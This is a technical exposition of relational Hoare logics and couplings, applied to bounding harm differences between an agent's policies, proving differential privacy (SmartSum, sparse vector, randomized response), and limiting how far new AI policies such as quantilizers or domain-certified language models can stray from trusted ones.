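Suppose each of the maintenance agent's attempts draws a number from 1 to 200. Policy A damages a record if the number is at most 4, and policy B only if it is 1. If both policies get the same numbers and finish their jobs at the same attempt, B never damages more records than A. pRHL can prove this without calculating either policy's expected harm. EasyCrypt, a proof assistant that implements pRHL, also has a "hopping" rule that combines such pairings with bounds on expected values. *Hopping Proofs of Expectation-Based Properties* (Avanzini, 2024) applies this rule to data structures and security proofs. With a rule of this kind, one can prove that A's bound of 0.025 also holds for B. But a yes-or-no postcondition cannot express how much less harm B does.

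### Rules for the average distance

Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2017), in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs*, extended pRHL to a logic called EpRHL. Its judgments also bound the average distance between the paired final states by a · d + b, where d is the distance between the starting states. Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity*, developed a calculus for the same purpose. It works backward from a relational expectation E, which gives each pair of states a non-negative number or infinity. For example, E can be |harm₁ − harm₂|, where the subscripts mark the two runs.

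The calculus compares two runs of the *same* program from different starting states:

| Statement | Relational preexpectation of E |
|---|---|
| `skip` | E |
| `x := e` | E with each run's value of e in place of its x |
| random draw of x | the smallest average of E over all couplings of the two draws |
| `S; T` | apply the rules to T, then to S |
| `if (φ) { S } else { T }` | the result for S if φ holds in both runs, the result for T if it holds in neither, and infinity otherwise |
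| `while (φ) { S }` | the least X that equals the result of S for X if φ holds in both runs, E if it holds in neither, and infinity otherwise |

The infinite values are a precaution, because if the two runs take different branches, they may stop with different probabilities, and then their final states have no coupling.

Finding the smallest average over all couplings can be difficult, but any coupling gives an upper bound on it. Park induction also works for pairs of runs. If a relational expectation I does not increase on average when both runs make one pass through a loop, and is at least E when both have left it, then I is an upper bound for the loop.

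### Policies A and B

To compare two policies, we need to combine them into one program that takes the method as an input. Below, `x :~ flip(p)` sets x to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise.

```
1  harm := 0;
2  done := 0;
3  while (done = 0) {
4      d :~ flip(p(method));
5      harm := harm + d;
6      done :~ flip(q(method))
7  }
```

Run 1 starts with method a and run 2 with method b, so they follow policies A and B. Both policies finish an attempt with probability 0.8. We can therefore give both runs the same result in line 6, so their loops run the same number of times. The damage flips in line 4 have probabilities 0.02 and 0.005, so they can't always agree. The best pairing has both runs damage a record with probability 0.005, only run 1 with probability 0.015, and neither with probability 0.98.

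As the invariant, take

I = |harm₁ − harm₂| + 0.01875 · [both jobs are unfinished],

with the value infinity if exactly one job is done. Working upwards through the loop body, line 6 leaves both jobs unfinished with probability 0.2, which reduces the extra term to 0.00375. Lines 4 and 5 widen the gap by at most 1, with probability 0.015. Together these give at most |harm₁ − harm₂| + 0.01875, so I passes the check. Both harms are 0 when the loop starts, so the average gap at the end is at most 0.01875 records.

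This equals the true difference in expected harm, 0.025 − 0.00625, because A never has less damage than B in this pairing. The proof did not use either number.

A worse pairing gives a looser bound. If the damage flips are independent, they disagree with probability 0.02 × 0.995 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0248, and the same calculation gives a bound of 0.031. The bound also depends on how the program is written. If line 5 were `if (d = 1) { harm := harm + 1 }`, the runs would take different branches whenever their flips disagree, and the rule for `if` would make the bound infinite.

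The calculus uses the postexpectation [harm₁ ≠ harm₂] to bound the probability that the two runs ever differ in the damage they cause. In each attempt, they start to differ with probability 0.015, and with probability 0.985 × 0.2 = 0.197 they still match and make another attempt. The bound r must satisfy 0.015 + 0.197r ≤ r, and the smallest such r is about 0.01868.

This is also an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two policies' harm. For a lower bound, Aguirre and colleagues take any function with values between 0 and 1 and calculate how much its expected value differs between the runs. The function [harm > 0] gives the exact distance, about 0.01863. The upper bound is slightly higher because it includes pairs in which both policies damage something but A damages more. A better coupling would match runs of B that damage one record with runs of A that also damage exactly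 one.

### Why the bound can be too high

The excess can be much larger than that. Aguirre and colleagues give this example:

```
if (b) { x :~ flip(1/2) } else { y :~ flip(1/2) };
if (b) { y :~ flip(1/2) } else { x :~ flip(1/2) }
```

Run 1 starts with b true, so it tosses x and then y. Run 2 starts with b false, so it tosses y and then x. In both runs, x and y end up as independent fair coin tosses. If the distance is 1 when the runs differ in x or y and 0 otherwise, the Kantorovich distance between their output distributions is 0.

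Suppose we calculate backwards, using the best possible coupling for each line. Before the second line, run 2 already has its final value of y, and run 1 has yet to toss its own. However we pair the tosses in that line, run 1's new y matches run 2's old one only half the time. The smallest average distance is therefore 1/2 for every pair of states the first line can produce, so no coupling of the first line can lower it. An average distance of 0 would require matching run 1's first toss with run 2's second, which a line-by-line calculation cannot do.

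For this reason, the calculus bounds the Kantorovich distance of a whole program instead of computing it exactly. Aguirre and colleagues prove that the bound is never too low, but it can be too high by any amount. In this example, the rule for `if` gives infinity because b differs between the runs.

### Two learning algorithms

The calculus can give useful bounds even for programs whose expected results nobody could calculate, such as learning algorithms. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly picks a random training example and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss (the error) on that example. Aguirre and colleagues compare two runs whose training sets each have n examples and differ in only one.

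They pair the random picks so that both runs always choose the same position in the training set. With probability 1 − 1/n, the runs see the same example, and the step moves their parameters no further apart. With probability 1/n, they see the example that differs, and the distance between their parameters grows by at most 2αL. Here α is the step size and L is a limit on how fast the loss changes with the parameters. Adding up the steps shows that the expected loss on any given example differs between the runs by at most

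(2L²/n) · (the sum of all step sizes).

With 10,000 training examples, L = 1 and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.002. Moritz Hardt and colleagues first proved this result by hand in 2016. It assumes a convex loss function, which excludes most neural networks.

Another proof is about TD(0), a method that estimates the future reward an agent can expect from each state if it follows a fixed policy. In each pass, TD(0) moves every estimate a fraction α of the way toward the sum of an observed reward and γ times the estimate for the next state, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

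Suppose two runs start from different initial estimates but see the same actions, rewards and next states. After N passes, the largest gap between their estimates is on average at most kᴺ times the original gap, where k = 1 − α + αγ. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, k is 0.99, so after 500 passes the average gap is less than 1% of the original. The initial estimates therefore have little effect on the final ones, although this does not prove that the final estimates are accurate.

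### Policies A and C

Policy C finishes an attempt with probability 0.5, and A with probability 0.8. However one pairs these flips, they disagree with probability at least 0.3, leaving one agent finished while the other continues. The rule for `while` assigns infinity to such pairs, so the bound is infinite, although the true difference in expected harm is only 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.015.

Two runs have synchronous control flow if they always take the same branches and make the same number of passes through each loop. A and B can do this, but A and C can't. For asynchronous runs, Aguirre and colleagues add a rule that lets one run wait after it has left the loop and applies the ordinary weakest preexpectation to the other. The rule requires that the loop stop with probability 1 and that a certain product shrink to 0 as the number of passes i grows. That product is the probability that a run is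 still in the loop after i passes, summed over both runs, times the largest distance possible by then. For A and C it is i · (0.2ⁱ + 0.5ⁱ), which does shrink to 0.

In one example, two runs toss the same biased coin a different number of times and count the heads. If p is the probability of heads, the expected distance between the counts is at most p times the difference in the number of tosses.

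For A and C, the invariant is again |harm₁ − harm₂| plus an extra term. The term is 0.025 if only A is unfinished, 0.01 if only C is, and some number c if both are. One attempt by both agents widens the gap by at most 0.015 on average. With the best pairing of the finishing flips, it leaves both jobs unfinished with probability 0.2 and only C's with probability 0.3. The check therefore requires

0.015 + 0.2c + 0.3 · 0.01 ≤ c,

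which gives c = 0.0225. This is finite, but it is one and a half times the true difference. Any damage that C does after A has finished widens the gap in the calculation, even though it brings C's expected harm *closer* to A's. With a minus sign before the last term on the left, c would be exactly 0.015. But a distance has no sign, so the calculation cannot subtract C's later damage.

### A logic that handles one program at a time

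Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic*, solve this problem with a logic called eRHL, which they presented at the POPL conference on programming languages in January 2025. Its judgments have the form

{φ} S ~ T {ψ},

where S and T can be entirely different programs and φ and ψ are relational expectations. The judgment is valid if, for every pair of starting states, the final states have a coupling under which the average of ψ is at most φ. VCVio's *Quantitative Relational Program Logic (eRHL)* documents a version of this logic in a library for machine-checked cryptographic proofs.

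eRHL's two-sided rules advance both programs together, much like the rules in the table above. Its one-sided rules advance one program while the other does nothing. The one-sided rule for loops is Park induction with the other program's state held fixed. A proof can work through S from start to finish, then do the same with T, and join the two parts with the rule for sequences, so the loops don't have to stay in step.

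pRHL has one-sided rules too, but its rule for loops requires a proof that the loop stops with probability 1. eRHL drops this requirement by giving runs that never stop an extra outcome, written ⋆. Any pair that contains ⋆ adds 0 to the average. This has an awkward consequence for harm, because the damage done by a run that stops also disappears from the average if its partner does not stop.

### The difference in harm as a judgment

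The main theorem of Avanzini and colleagues covers postexpectations of the form f₁ + g₂, where f depends only on the final state of S and g only on the final state of T. If both programs stop with probability 1, the judgment {φ} S ~ T {f₁ + g₂} is provable if and only if it is valid. It is valid if and only if, for all starting states, φ is at least the expected value of f after S plus the expected value of g after T.

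The difference harm₁ − harm₂ almost has this form, but it can be negative, which eRHL does not allow. We can fix this if harm never exceeds some cap H, because harm₁ + (H − harm₂) is then a sum of two non-negative terms. Take the judgment

{b + H} A ~ C {harm₁ + (H − harm₂)}.

By the theorem, this is provable exactly when A's expected harm, plus H, minus C's expected harm, is at most b + H, that is, when A's expected harm exceeds C's by at most b. eRHL can therefore prove every true bound of this kind. Avanzini and colleagues use the same shift by a constant for total variation distance, and for the Kantorovich distance when outcomes are at most a fixed distance apart.

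The number of damaged records has no cap, so we have to add one. The simplest choice is H = 1, which counts only whether there was any damage. The postexpectation is then [harm₁ > 0] + [harm₂ = 0], and each term needs its own one-program invariant:

| Program | Postexpectation | Check for an unfinished, undamaged state | Smallest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [harm > 0] | 0.02 + 0.196r ≤ r | r ≈ 0.0249 |
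| C | [harm = 0] | 0.4975 + 0.4975s ≤ s | s ≈ 0.9900 |

The solutions add up to about 1.0149. Subtracting H = 1 gives b ≈ 0.0149, so policy A's probability of doing any damage is at most 0.0149 higher than C's. If we count up to ten damaged records instead, the smallest possible b equals 0.015 to more than 20 decimal places, because the agent almost never damages more than ten.

This proof works with any coupling of the two runs, including independent runs, because the average of a sum does not depend on the coupling. It still contains a lower bound on C's harm, expressed as an upper bound on H − harm₂. The earlier lower bound on A's probability of damage used the same idea.

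This argument requires termination. If policy C never stopped, every pair would contain ⋆, and the average would be 0. The judgment would then be valid even for b = −H, as though A did H *less* harm than C. eRHL proves only upper bounds, so it cannot show that a program stops with probability 1, but we already have a separate proof of this for A and C.

The theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but someone still has to find the invariants. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the preexpectations have short formulas, because eRHL allows any function as a preexpectation.

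### What pairing still adds

A proof about the difference in expected harm compares only averages, so it cannot distinguish two policies with the same expected harm, even if their outcomes are very different. Pairing is the more direct way to bound the Kantorovich or total variation distance.

Pairing can also make absolute levels of harm irrelevant. In the earlier example, the database is either quiet or busy throughout the job, and A's damage probability per attempt is 0.02 when it is quiet and 0.08 when it is busy. Suppose B's probabilities are 0.005 and 0.065. A's highest expected harm is 0.1 and B's lowest is 0.00625, so subtracting these two bounds gives 0.09375.

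If both runs start with the same load, however, their damage flips disagree with probability 0.015 whether the database is quiet or busy. The earlier invariant works unchanged and gives 0.01875. A split proof can also reach this number, but it involves calculating each policy's harm separately for each load. With a detailed world model, this could require a lot of work on parts of the environment that affect both policies equally.

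eRHL's adversary rule covers cases where expected harm can't be calculated because part of the program is unknown. The same unknown code runs on both sides and can call a known procedure, which differs between the sides. The proof must show that each call preserves an invariant that does not depend on any variable the unknown code can change. As long as the procedure has returned the same answers on both sides, the unknown code does the same thing in both runs. After a specified "bad event", the runs may behave differently, and the proof needs a different bound that holds from then on.

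Avanzini and colleagues apply the rule to a standard result in cryptography. An attacker who makes at most Q queries tries to tell a random function on n elements from a random permutation, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. The proof pairs the answers so that they agree until the function repeats an output. After i different queries, the next new query causes a repeat with probability at most i/n. Adding these probabilities bounds the difference by Q(Q − 1)/(2n), whatever the attacker's code does. For 100 queries and a million elements, the bound is about 0.005.

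The same reasoning applies to the maintenance agent. Suppose an unknown user orders up to five jobs and sees how many records the agent damaged in each. Under the earlier pairing, the reports from A and B differ in any one job with probability at most about 0.0187. The user behaves identically in both runs until the reports differ. The probability that the user ever reacts differently is therefore at most 5 × 0.0187, or about 0.093.

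If the user could then cause any amount of harm up to a cap of 10, the expected harm could differ by as much as 0.93. If the user ignored the reports, the difference would be at most 5 × 0.01875, or about 0.094. The two policies differ very little in the damage they do directly, so most of the 0.93 bound comes from how the user might respond to the reports.

### From sums to all bounded postexpectations

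The 2024 theorem does not directly cover a postexpectation such as |harm₁ − harm₂|, which is not a sum of one term per program. Barthe, Gao and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality*, which is mainly about quantum programs but also proves that eRHL is complete for ordinary probabilistic programs that stop with probability 1 and all postexpectations that stay below some constant.

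Their proof uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a theorem that turns a minimum over couplings into a maximum over sums. Let c(x, y) be the postexpectation. Consider all non-negative functions f and g and whole numbers n with

f(x) + g(y) ≤ c(x, y) + n for all x and y.

The theorem states that the smallest average of c over all couplings equals the least upper bound of E[f] + E[g] − n. A judgment about c is therefore valid exactly when a family of judgments about sums are all valid, and eRHL can prove each of those. For c = |harm₁ − harm₂|, the judgment about the difference in expected harm is the member of this family with f = harm, g = H − harm and n = H, where H is a whole number.

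The proof uses eRHL's rule of consequence to get from the family back to c. An ordinary rule of consequence lets one raise the preexpectation or lower the postexpectation. The much stronger version in eRHL lets one judgment replace another whenever the validity of the old one implies the validity of the new one, for all starting states and all distributions of final states. That implication is itself a claim about which couplings exist, and eRHL's rules don't help to prove it. Barthe and colleagues note that one can bring in any theorem about couplings this way, including the duality theorem. Completeness thus assumes that someone has already proved the necessary mathematics outside the logic.

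*Complete Relational Logic for Infinite-Dimensional Quantum Programs with Unbounded Assertions* (Barthe, Gao and colleagues, later in 2025) presents a closely related logic with a separate rule for duality. For programs that stop with probability 1, this rule, the ordinary rule of consequence and a rule for weakest preexpectations are enough to prove every valid judgment. Postexpectations can be negative and need no upper bound, but they must stay above some constant. The comparison of A with C can then be written as {b} A ~ C {harm₁ − harm₂}, and only C's harm needs a cap.

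The duality rule has one premise for every suitable pair of functions, usually infinitely many, so a proof has to handle them all at once. In one example, the paper compares a coin x that shows 1 with probability 1/4 to two fair coins y and z, and proves that x has the same distribution as "y and z are both 1". pRHL's rule for random draws cannot match one draw with two. To use the duality rule, one takes any f and g such that f(x) + g(y, z) ≤ 0 for all values where x = 1 if and only if y = z = 1, and shows that their expected values add up to at most 0. The fair coins have four equally likely results, three paired with x = 0 and one with x = 1, so the expected values add up to the average of four sums f(x) + g(y, z), each at most 0.

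## Differential privacy as a bound that holds for every event

The proofs so far pair two runs to bound an average gap. Pairing can also bound how much more likely an event is in one run than in the other. Privacy research has developed these bounds the most.

Differential privacy is a requirement on programs that publish results computed from personal data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Two databases are adjacent if they differ only in one person's data. A program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent databases d and d′ and every event E,

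P(M(d) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ E) + δ.

For ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer who reads the published result would reject a person with probability 1% if that person's data were left out. If δ is tiny, including the data can raise this probability to at most about 1.1%. The same factor limits the increase in probability of anything else a reader might do with the result, so nobody has to list the possible consequences in advance.

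*Formalization of security* (2026) notes that differential privacy is a relational property, because it compares the outputs of one algorithm on two closely related inputs. Logics that reason about pairs of runs are therefore well suited to it.

### Noise and the privacy budget

The usual way to protect a number is to add random noise. The Laplace mechanism adds a whole number ν with probability proportional to e^(−ε·|ν|). Suppose the true answer is 40 for one database and 41 for the other. To publish 45, the program has to draw noise of 5 in the first case and 4 in the second, and their probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε. No other published number gives a larger factor, so the noisy answer is (ε, 0)-differentially private. If one person can change the true answer by up to k, the privacy level is kε.

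A smaller ε requires more noise. With ε = 0.1, the published number is within 30 of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of 30 is negligible for a count of 10,000 patients but not for a count of 40.

By the sequential composition theorem, publishing an (ε₁, δ₁)-private result and then an (ε₂, δ₂)-private one is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private, even if the second computation depends on the first result. One can therefore fix a total ε in advance and subtract each noisy step's ε from it. Further processing of a published result does not increase ε or δ, as long as it does not use the private data again.

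For long computations, adding up the ε values gives a loose bound. If a program publishes 1,000 results with ε = 0.01 each, sequential composition gives ε = 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. The advanced composition theorem gives ε ≈ 1.76, a factor of about 5.8, if we allow a δ of one in a million. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues, 2016) builds this theorem into a program logic, along with rules for programs that answer an adversary's questions one at a time.

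### Approximate couplings

They extended apRHL, a version of pRHL that tracks ε and δ. Barthe, Koepf and colleagues introduced apRHL, together with a machine-checked implementation, in *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*. Judgments in apRHL are like those of pRHL, except that the postcondition has to hold under an approximate coupling.

An approximate coupling consists of two joint distributions, L and R, instead of one:

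- The first members of the pairs in L follow the first program's output distribution.
- The second members of the pairs in R follow the second program's output distribution.
- Every possible pair in L or R satisfies the postcondition.
- Every set of pairs has a probability under L of at most e^ε times its probability under R, plus δ.

If the postcondition is "the outputs are equal", this is the privacy inequality. The probability that the first program's output lies in E equals the probability that L assigns to pairs of equal outputs in E. This is at most e^ε times the probability that R assigns to the same pairs, plus δ. The probability that R assigns to those pairs equals the probability that the second program's output lies in E.

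Now write `lap(ε, v)` for the value v plus Laplace noise with parameter ε, and let v₁ and v₂ be the true values in the two runs. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, gave a rule that lets a proof choose how far apart the noisy results are:

| Relation between the noisy results | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both are equal | ε · \|v₁ − v₂\| |
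| They differ by as much as the true values (same noise) | 0 |
| The one in run 2 is higher by k | ε · \|k + v₁ − v₂\| |

The last row includes the other two as special cases. (The original apRHL covers only discrete noise like this, but *Approximate Relational Hoare Logic for Continuous Random Samplings* (2016) extends it to continuous distributions.)

### A derivation with running totals

Suppose a hospital publishes the total number of flu cases so far at the end of each day. It could add noise to each day's count and sum the noisy counts, but after 52 weeks the total would contain 364 noise values. An algorithm known as SmartSum replaces the daily noise with fresh noise on the whole week's count whenever a week ends:

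```
1  while (days remain) {
2      if (the week ends today) {
3          x :~ lap(ε, week + today);
4          base := base + x;
5          total := base;
6          week := 0
7      } else {
8          x :~ lap(ε, today);
9          total := total + x;
10         week := week + today
11     };
12     publish total
13 }
```

After 52 weeks, the total contains only 52 noise values. Suppose each patient counts as a case on one day at most, and compare two runs in which the count for one Tuesday differs by 1. The proof gives both runs equal noisy results in every step:

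| Day | Noisy value | Difference between the true values | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before that Tuesday | `today` or `week + today` | 0 | 0 |
| That Tuesday | `today` | 1 | ε |
| Wednesday to Saturday | `today` | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday | `week + today` | 1 | ε |
| After that Sunday | `today` or `week + today` | 0 | 0 |

On Sunday, line 6 sets `week` to 0 in both runs, which removes the last difference between them. All published totals are equal, so the program is (2ε, 0)-differentially private for any number of days. Adding ε for every day would give a bound of 364ε after 52 weeks.

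*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) turns the budget into an ordinary program variable and merges both runs into a single program. Each noisy step becomes a nondeterministic choice that gives both runs the same arbitrary value and adds ε · |v₁ − v₂| to the budget variable. Because the merged program contains no probabilities, a classical Hoare triple can prove the original program private by showing that the merged program always ends with equal outputs and a budget of at most 2ε.

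*Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products* (Yavuz, 2026) applies this method to SmartSum in TLA+, a specification language without probabilities. As in the table, the loop invariant is that the budget spent is 0 before the loop reaches the changed day, at most ε while the week's counts differ, and at most 2ε afterwards.

Another of Yavuz's examples shows where δ comes from. A program publishes the exact answer to a query, such as a median age, but only if the answer is stable. It calculates how many changes to the database are certain to leave the answer the same, adds noise to this number, and publishes the answer only if the result is above a threshold T. If two adjacent databases have the same answer, their stability numbers differ by at most 1, so the noise hides the difference with a privacy loss of at most ε. If their answers differ, both numbers are 0, so the program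 publishes an answer only if the noise alone exceeds T, which has probability at most 2e^(−εT). This bound is δ, about 6 in ten million for ε = 0.1 and T = 150.

### The sparse vector technique

Some programs are much more private than composition suggests. Above Threshold, the core of the sparse vector technique, goes through a list of n queries and returns the number of the first one whose answer is roughly above a threshold:

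```
1  T :~ lap(ε/2, threshold);
2  result := none;
3  i := 1;
4  while (i ≤ n) {
5      S :~ lap(ε/4, answer(i));
6      if (S ≥ T and result = none) { result := i } else { skip };
7      i := i + 1
8  }
```

The program is (ε, 0)-differentially private however many queries there are. One person can change each answer by at most 1, so under sequential composition each noisy answer adds ε/4 to the privacy bound, and a thousand queries give 250ε. This bound is weaker because it would hold even if the program published every noisy answer, when it publishes only one number.

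Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues prove the smaller cost by treating each possible result separately. For a given i, they show that if run 1 returns i, then run 2 does too:

| Noisy value | Pairing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | T₂ = T₁ + 1 | ε/2 |
| Answers before query i | same noise in both runs | 0 |
| Answer to query i | S₂ = S₁ + 1 | at most ε/2 |
| Answers after query i | same noise in both runs | 0 |

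If run 1 returns i, all its earlier noisy answers were below T₁. With the same noise, run 2's earlier answers are at most 1 higher, so they stay below T₁ + 1, which is T₂. At query i, S₁ is at least T₁, so S₂ is at least T₂ and run 2 also returns i. Query i adds at most ε/2 to the privacy loss, because run 2's true answer can be 1 lower than run 1's while its threshold is 1 higher, so the noise has to make up a difference of at most 2.

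This proves that the probability of returning i in run 1 is at most e^ε times the probability in run 2. Summing this inequality over the results in an event E gives the same bound for E. The proof uses a different pairing for each i, and none of these pairings makes the results equal for every i.

The same proof reveals a mistake in a variant of the algorithm that returns the noisy answer S itself. Researchers thought this variant was private until others found errors in its privacy proof. The problem is obvious in the coupling argument, where S₂ = S₁ + 1 and the two runs therefore publish different numbers. Adding fresh noise to the answer before publishing it makes the variant 2ε-differentially private.

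A private program can contain steps that are not private for any ε. One-sided Laplace noise is never negative, so the result 40 is possible when the true value is 40 but not when it is 41. But a program that adds this noise to every option's score and returns the option with the highest noisy score can still be private. For each option i, the proof uses the same noise for all other options and makes option i's noisy score 1 higher in run 2. This never requires less noise in run 2 than in run 1, so one-sided noise allows it.

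### An exact test for privacy

Many private programs do not consist of standard noisy steps, and apRHL has no suitable rules for them. eRHL, the logic with number-valued pre- and postexpectations from the previous section, has no such gap for programs that stop with probability 1. Avanzini and colleagues prove that such a program C is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when eRHL can prove, for every event E and all adjacent starting states,

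{e^ε + δ} C ~ C {[E]₁ + e^ε · [not E]₂}.

The postexpectation averages P₁(E) + e^ε · (1 − P₂(E)), which is at most e^ε + δ exactly when P₁(E) ≤ e^ε · P₂(E) + δ. Each term depends on only one run, so eRHL's completeness theorem guarantees a proof whenever this bound holds.

Randomized response, a survey method from 1965, is a simple case that apRHL cannot handle. Each person tosses a coin in secret and, depending on the result, gives either a random answer or the true one:

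```
1  coin :~ flip(1/2);
2  if (coin = 1) { answer :~ flip(1/2) } else { answer := truth }
```

A person whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. If 35% of all answers are "yes", the surveyor can estimate that the true share is 20%, but no single answer reveals much about the person who gave it.

apRHL charges each branch separately. If the coin calls for a random answer, both runs can give the same one at no cost. If it calls for the truth, their answers differ with certainty, and no finite ε covers that. The program is private only because readers cannot tell which branch produced an answer, so a proof has to average over the two branches.

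eRHL does this. Take the event E that the answer is "yes", and suppose the truth is "yes" in run 1 and "no" in run 2. Using the same coin results in both runs, we work backwards:

| Point in the program | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Start of the random branch | 1/2 + e^ε/2 |
| Start of the truthful branch | 1 + e^ε |
| Before the first coin toss | 3/4 + 3e^ε/4 |

The last value must be at most e^ε, so e^ε ≥ 3. The event "no" gives the same condition when the two truths are swapped, and all other cases give weaker conditions. The smallest ε for which randomized response is private is therefore ln 3, about 1.10.

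Avanzini and colleagues also use eRHL to prove that random sampling improves privacy. Suppose an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and we run it on a random selection that includes each record with probability γ. If adjacent databases differ by one blanked record, the whole procedure is (ε′, γδ)-differentially private, where

ε′ = ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)).

For ε = 1 and γ = 0.01, ε′ is only about 0.017, because the record that differs usually has no influence. Privacy methods for machine learning often rely on this effect, since training commonly uses random subsets of the data anyway.

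### From events to expected harm

The privacy inequality can also compare a new policy with a trusted one. Keep the world model and the starting state fixed, and suppose that every event E about the final state satisfies

P_new(E) ≤ e^ε · P_old(E) + δ.

If the harm function h never exceeds a cap H, then

new expected harm ≤ e^ε · old expected harm + δH.

With δ = 0, this is the earlier limit for K = e^ε. To prove it for any δ, suppose first that harm is a whole number. Harm then equals the number of levels it reaches (a harm of 3 reaches levels 1, 2 and 3), so the expected harm is P(h ≥ 1) + P(h ≥ 2) + … + P(h ≥ H). The assumption gives an inequality for each of these H events. Adding them shows that the new expected harm is at most e^ε times the old expected harm, plus δ for each level, or δH in total. If harm can take other values, the integral of P(h ≥ t) from t = 0 to H replaces the sum,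 and the rest of the proof is the same.

If ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁶, H = 1 and the old expected harm is 0.01, the new expected harm is at most about 0.01105. Total variation distance gives a much weaker bound. If the inequality also holds with the policies swapped, the distance is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) plus a negligible term from δ, or about 0.05, which would allow an expected harm of 0.06. If the inequality holds in only one direction, the distance can be as large as about 0.095.

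The difference is greater for rarer harms. If the old expected harm is 0.00001, the ratio bound is about 0.000012, but the total variation bound is still about 0.05.

The inequality for events does not involve harm, so a proof of it covers every harm function whose values stay within the cap. This helps when people disagree about what counts as harm, because the same ε and δ apply to each person's harm function, including any proposed after the system is in use. Each person still needs to know the trusted policy's expected harm by their own measure, but they may be able to estimate it from past experience with that policy.

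No weaker condition would guarantee this bound on expected harm for all harm functions, because applying the bound to the function that equals H when E happens and 0 otherwise gives the inequality for E.

One can prove such a limit in eRHL by replacing the two copies of C in the privacy judgment C ~ C with the programs for the new and the trusted policy. The completeness theorem still applies.

If the policies differ in only one choice, we can prove the limit without a world model. Everything the environment does afterwards counts as further processing of that choice, so a limit for the choice also holds for the final state. Suppose the trusted policy picks a method once per job, choosing a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8, while the new policy uses 0.22 and 0.78. Neither choice becomes more than 1.1 times as likely, so expected harm rises by at most 10%, whatever the two methods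 do. This limit has no δ term, so harm needs no cap. With the earlier figures for a and b, the old expected harm is 0.01, the bound is 0.011, and the true new value is about 0.0104.

### Policies built to stay close

Privacy mechanisms satisfy the inequality because their noise is designed to, and a policy can be designed to satisfy it too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers". A 0.1-quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person would probably do, and picks at random from the top 10% of that distribution, ranked by expected utility. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. In the notation above, ε = ln 10 and δ = 0. A factor of ten is large by the standards of privacy, but it may be acceptable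 if actions drawn from the base distribution almost never do serious harm.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, applied a limit of this kind to copying. They require that, for each copyrighted work, no output be more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under a "safe" model trained without access to that work. Summing over all outputs that resemble the work shows that the model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce any of them. The requirement applies only to outputs, so a model that stored all its training data could meet it if it never reproduced the data, even though storing the data would violate differential privacy. The resulting actions are likewise what matter for policies.

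*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents a method for keeping a chatbot on its intended subject. A large language model proposes a response, and a small "guide" model, trained only on text about that subject, calculates the response's probability. The system rejects the response if the large model's probability for it is too high relative to the guide's. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so a manipulative prompt cannot change its probabilities, and the resulting bound on each response's probability holds for every prompt.

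### Where the transfer breaks down

If the trusted policy never takes an action, multiplying that action's probability by e^ε still gives 0 for any finite ε, so δ has to be at least the probability that the new policy takes such an action. If δ is one in a million, the bound on expected harm grows by H/1,000,000, which is small unless H is very large.

The limit applies equally to all new actions, including safer ones. Suppose the new policy always uses a method that never damages anything, but the trusted policy never used it. Then δ has to be 1 and the bound is at least H, even though the true expected harm is 0. One could instead compare only the number of damaged records. "No damage" has a probability of about 0.99 under the trusted policy and 1 under the new one, so ε ≈ 0.01 is enough. But this requires a world model, and it covers only harm functions that depend on that number, so the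 proof no longer applies for people who care about other kinds of harm.

The bound weakens as runs get longer. If the maintenance agent picks a method before every attempt, with the same probabilities as above, the event "method a in all n attempts" becomes up to 1.1ⁿ times as likely. This factor has no upper limit because the number of attempts has none. We can use δ to cover runs with more than four attempts, which have probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The factor for the remaining runs is at most 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. This gives a bound of about 0.016 on the probability of any damage, compared with a true value of about 0.0104.

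The bound soon becomes useless for longer sequences of actions. Three 0.1-quantilized decisions in a row allow a factor of 1,000, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For text, the ratio between the probabilities that two models assign typically grows exponentially with length. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with a large model that gives each token (a word or word fragment) twice the probability that the guide does, so the ratio is 1,024 after ten tokens. They therefore allow a fixed factor per token, and the resulting bound is useful only if the guide's probability for an unwanted response shrinks faster with length than this allowance grows.

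The guarantee is also only as good as the trusted policy. If that policy destroys half the database after a certain request, the new policy may do so as well, and an attacker can keep sending that request. The old expected harm in the bound must therefore be the value for the same starting state, not an average over typical requests. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. Even the safe model will comply, so their requirement allows any other model to do the same. They consider this reasonable, since a word processor does not infringe copyright when someone pastes a text into it. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the requirement and still enable verbatim copying.

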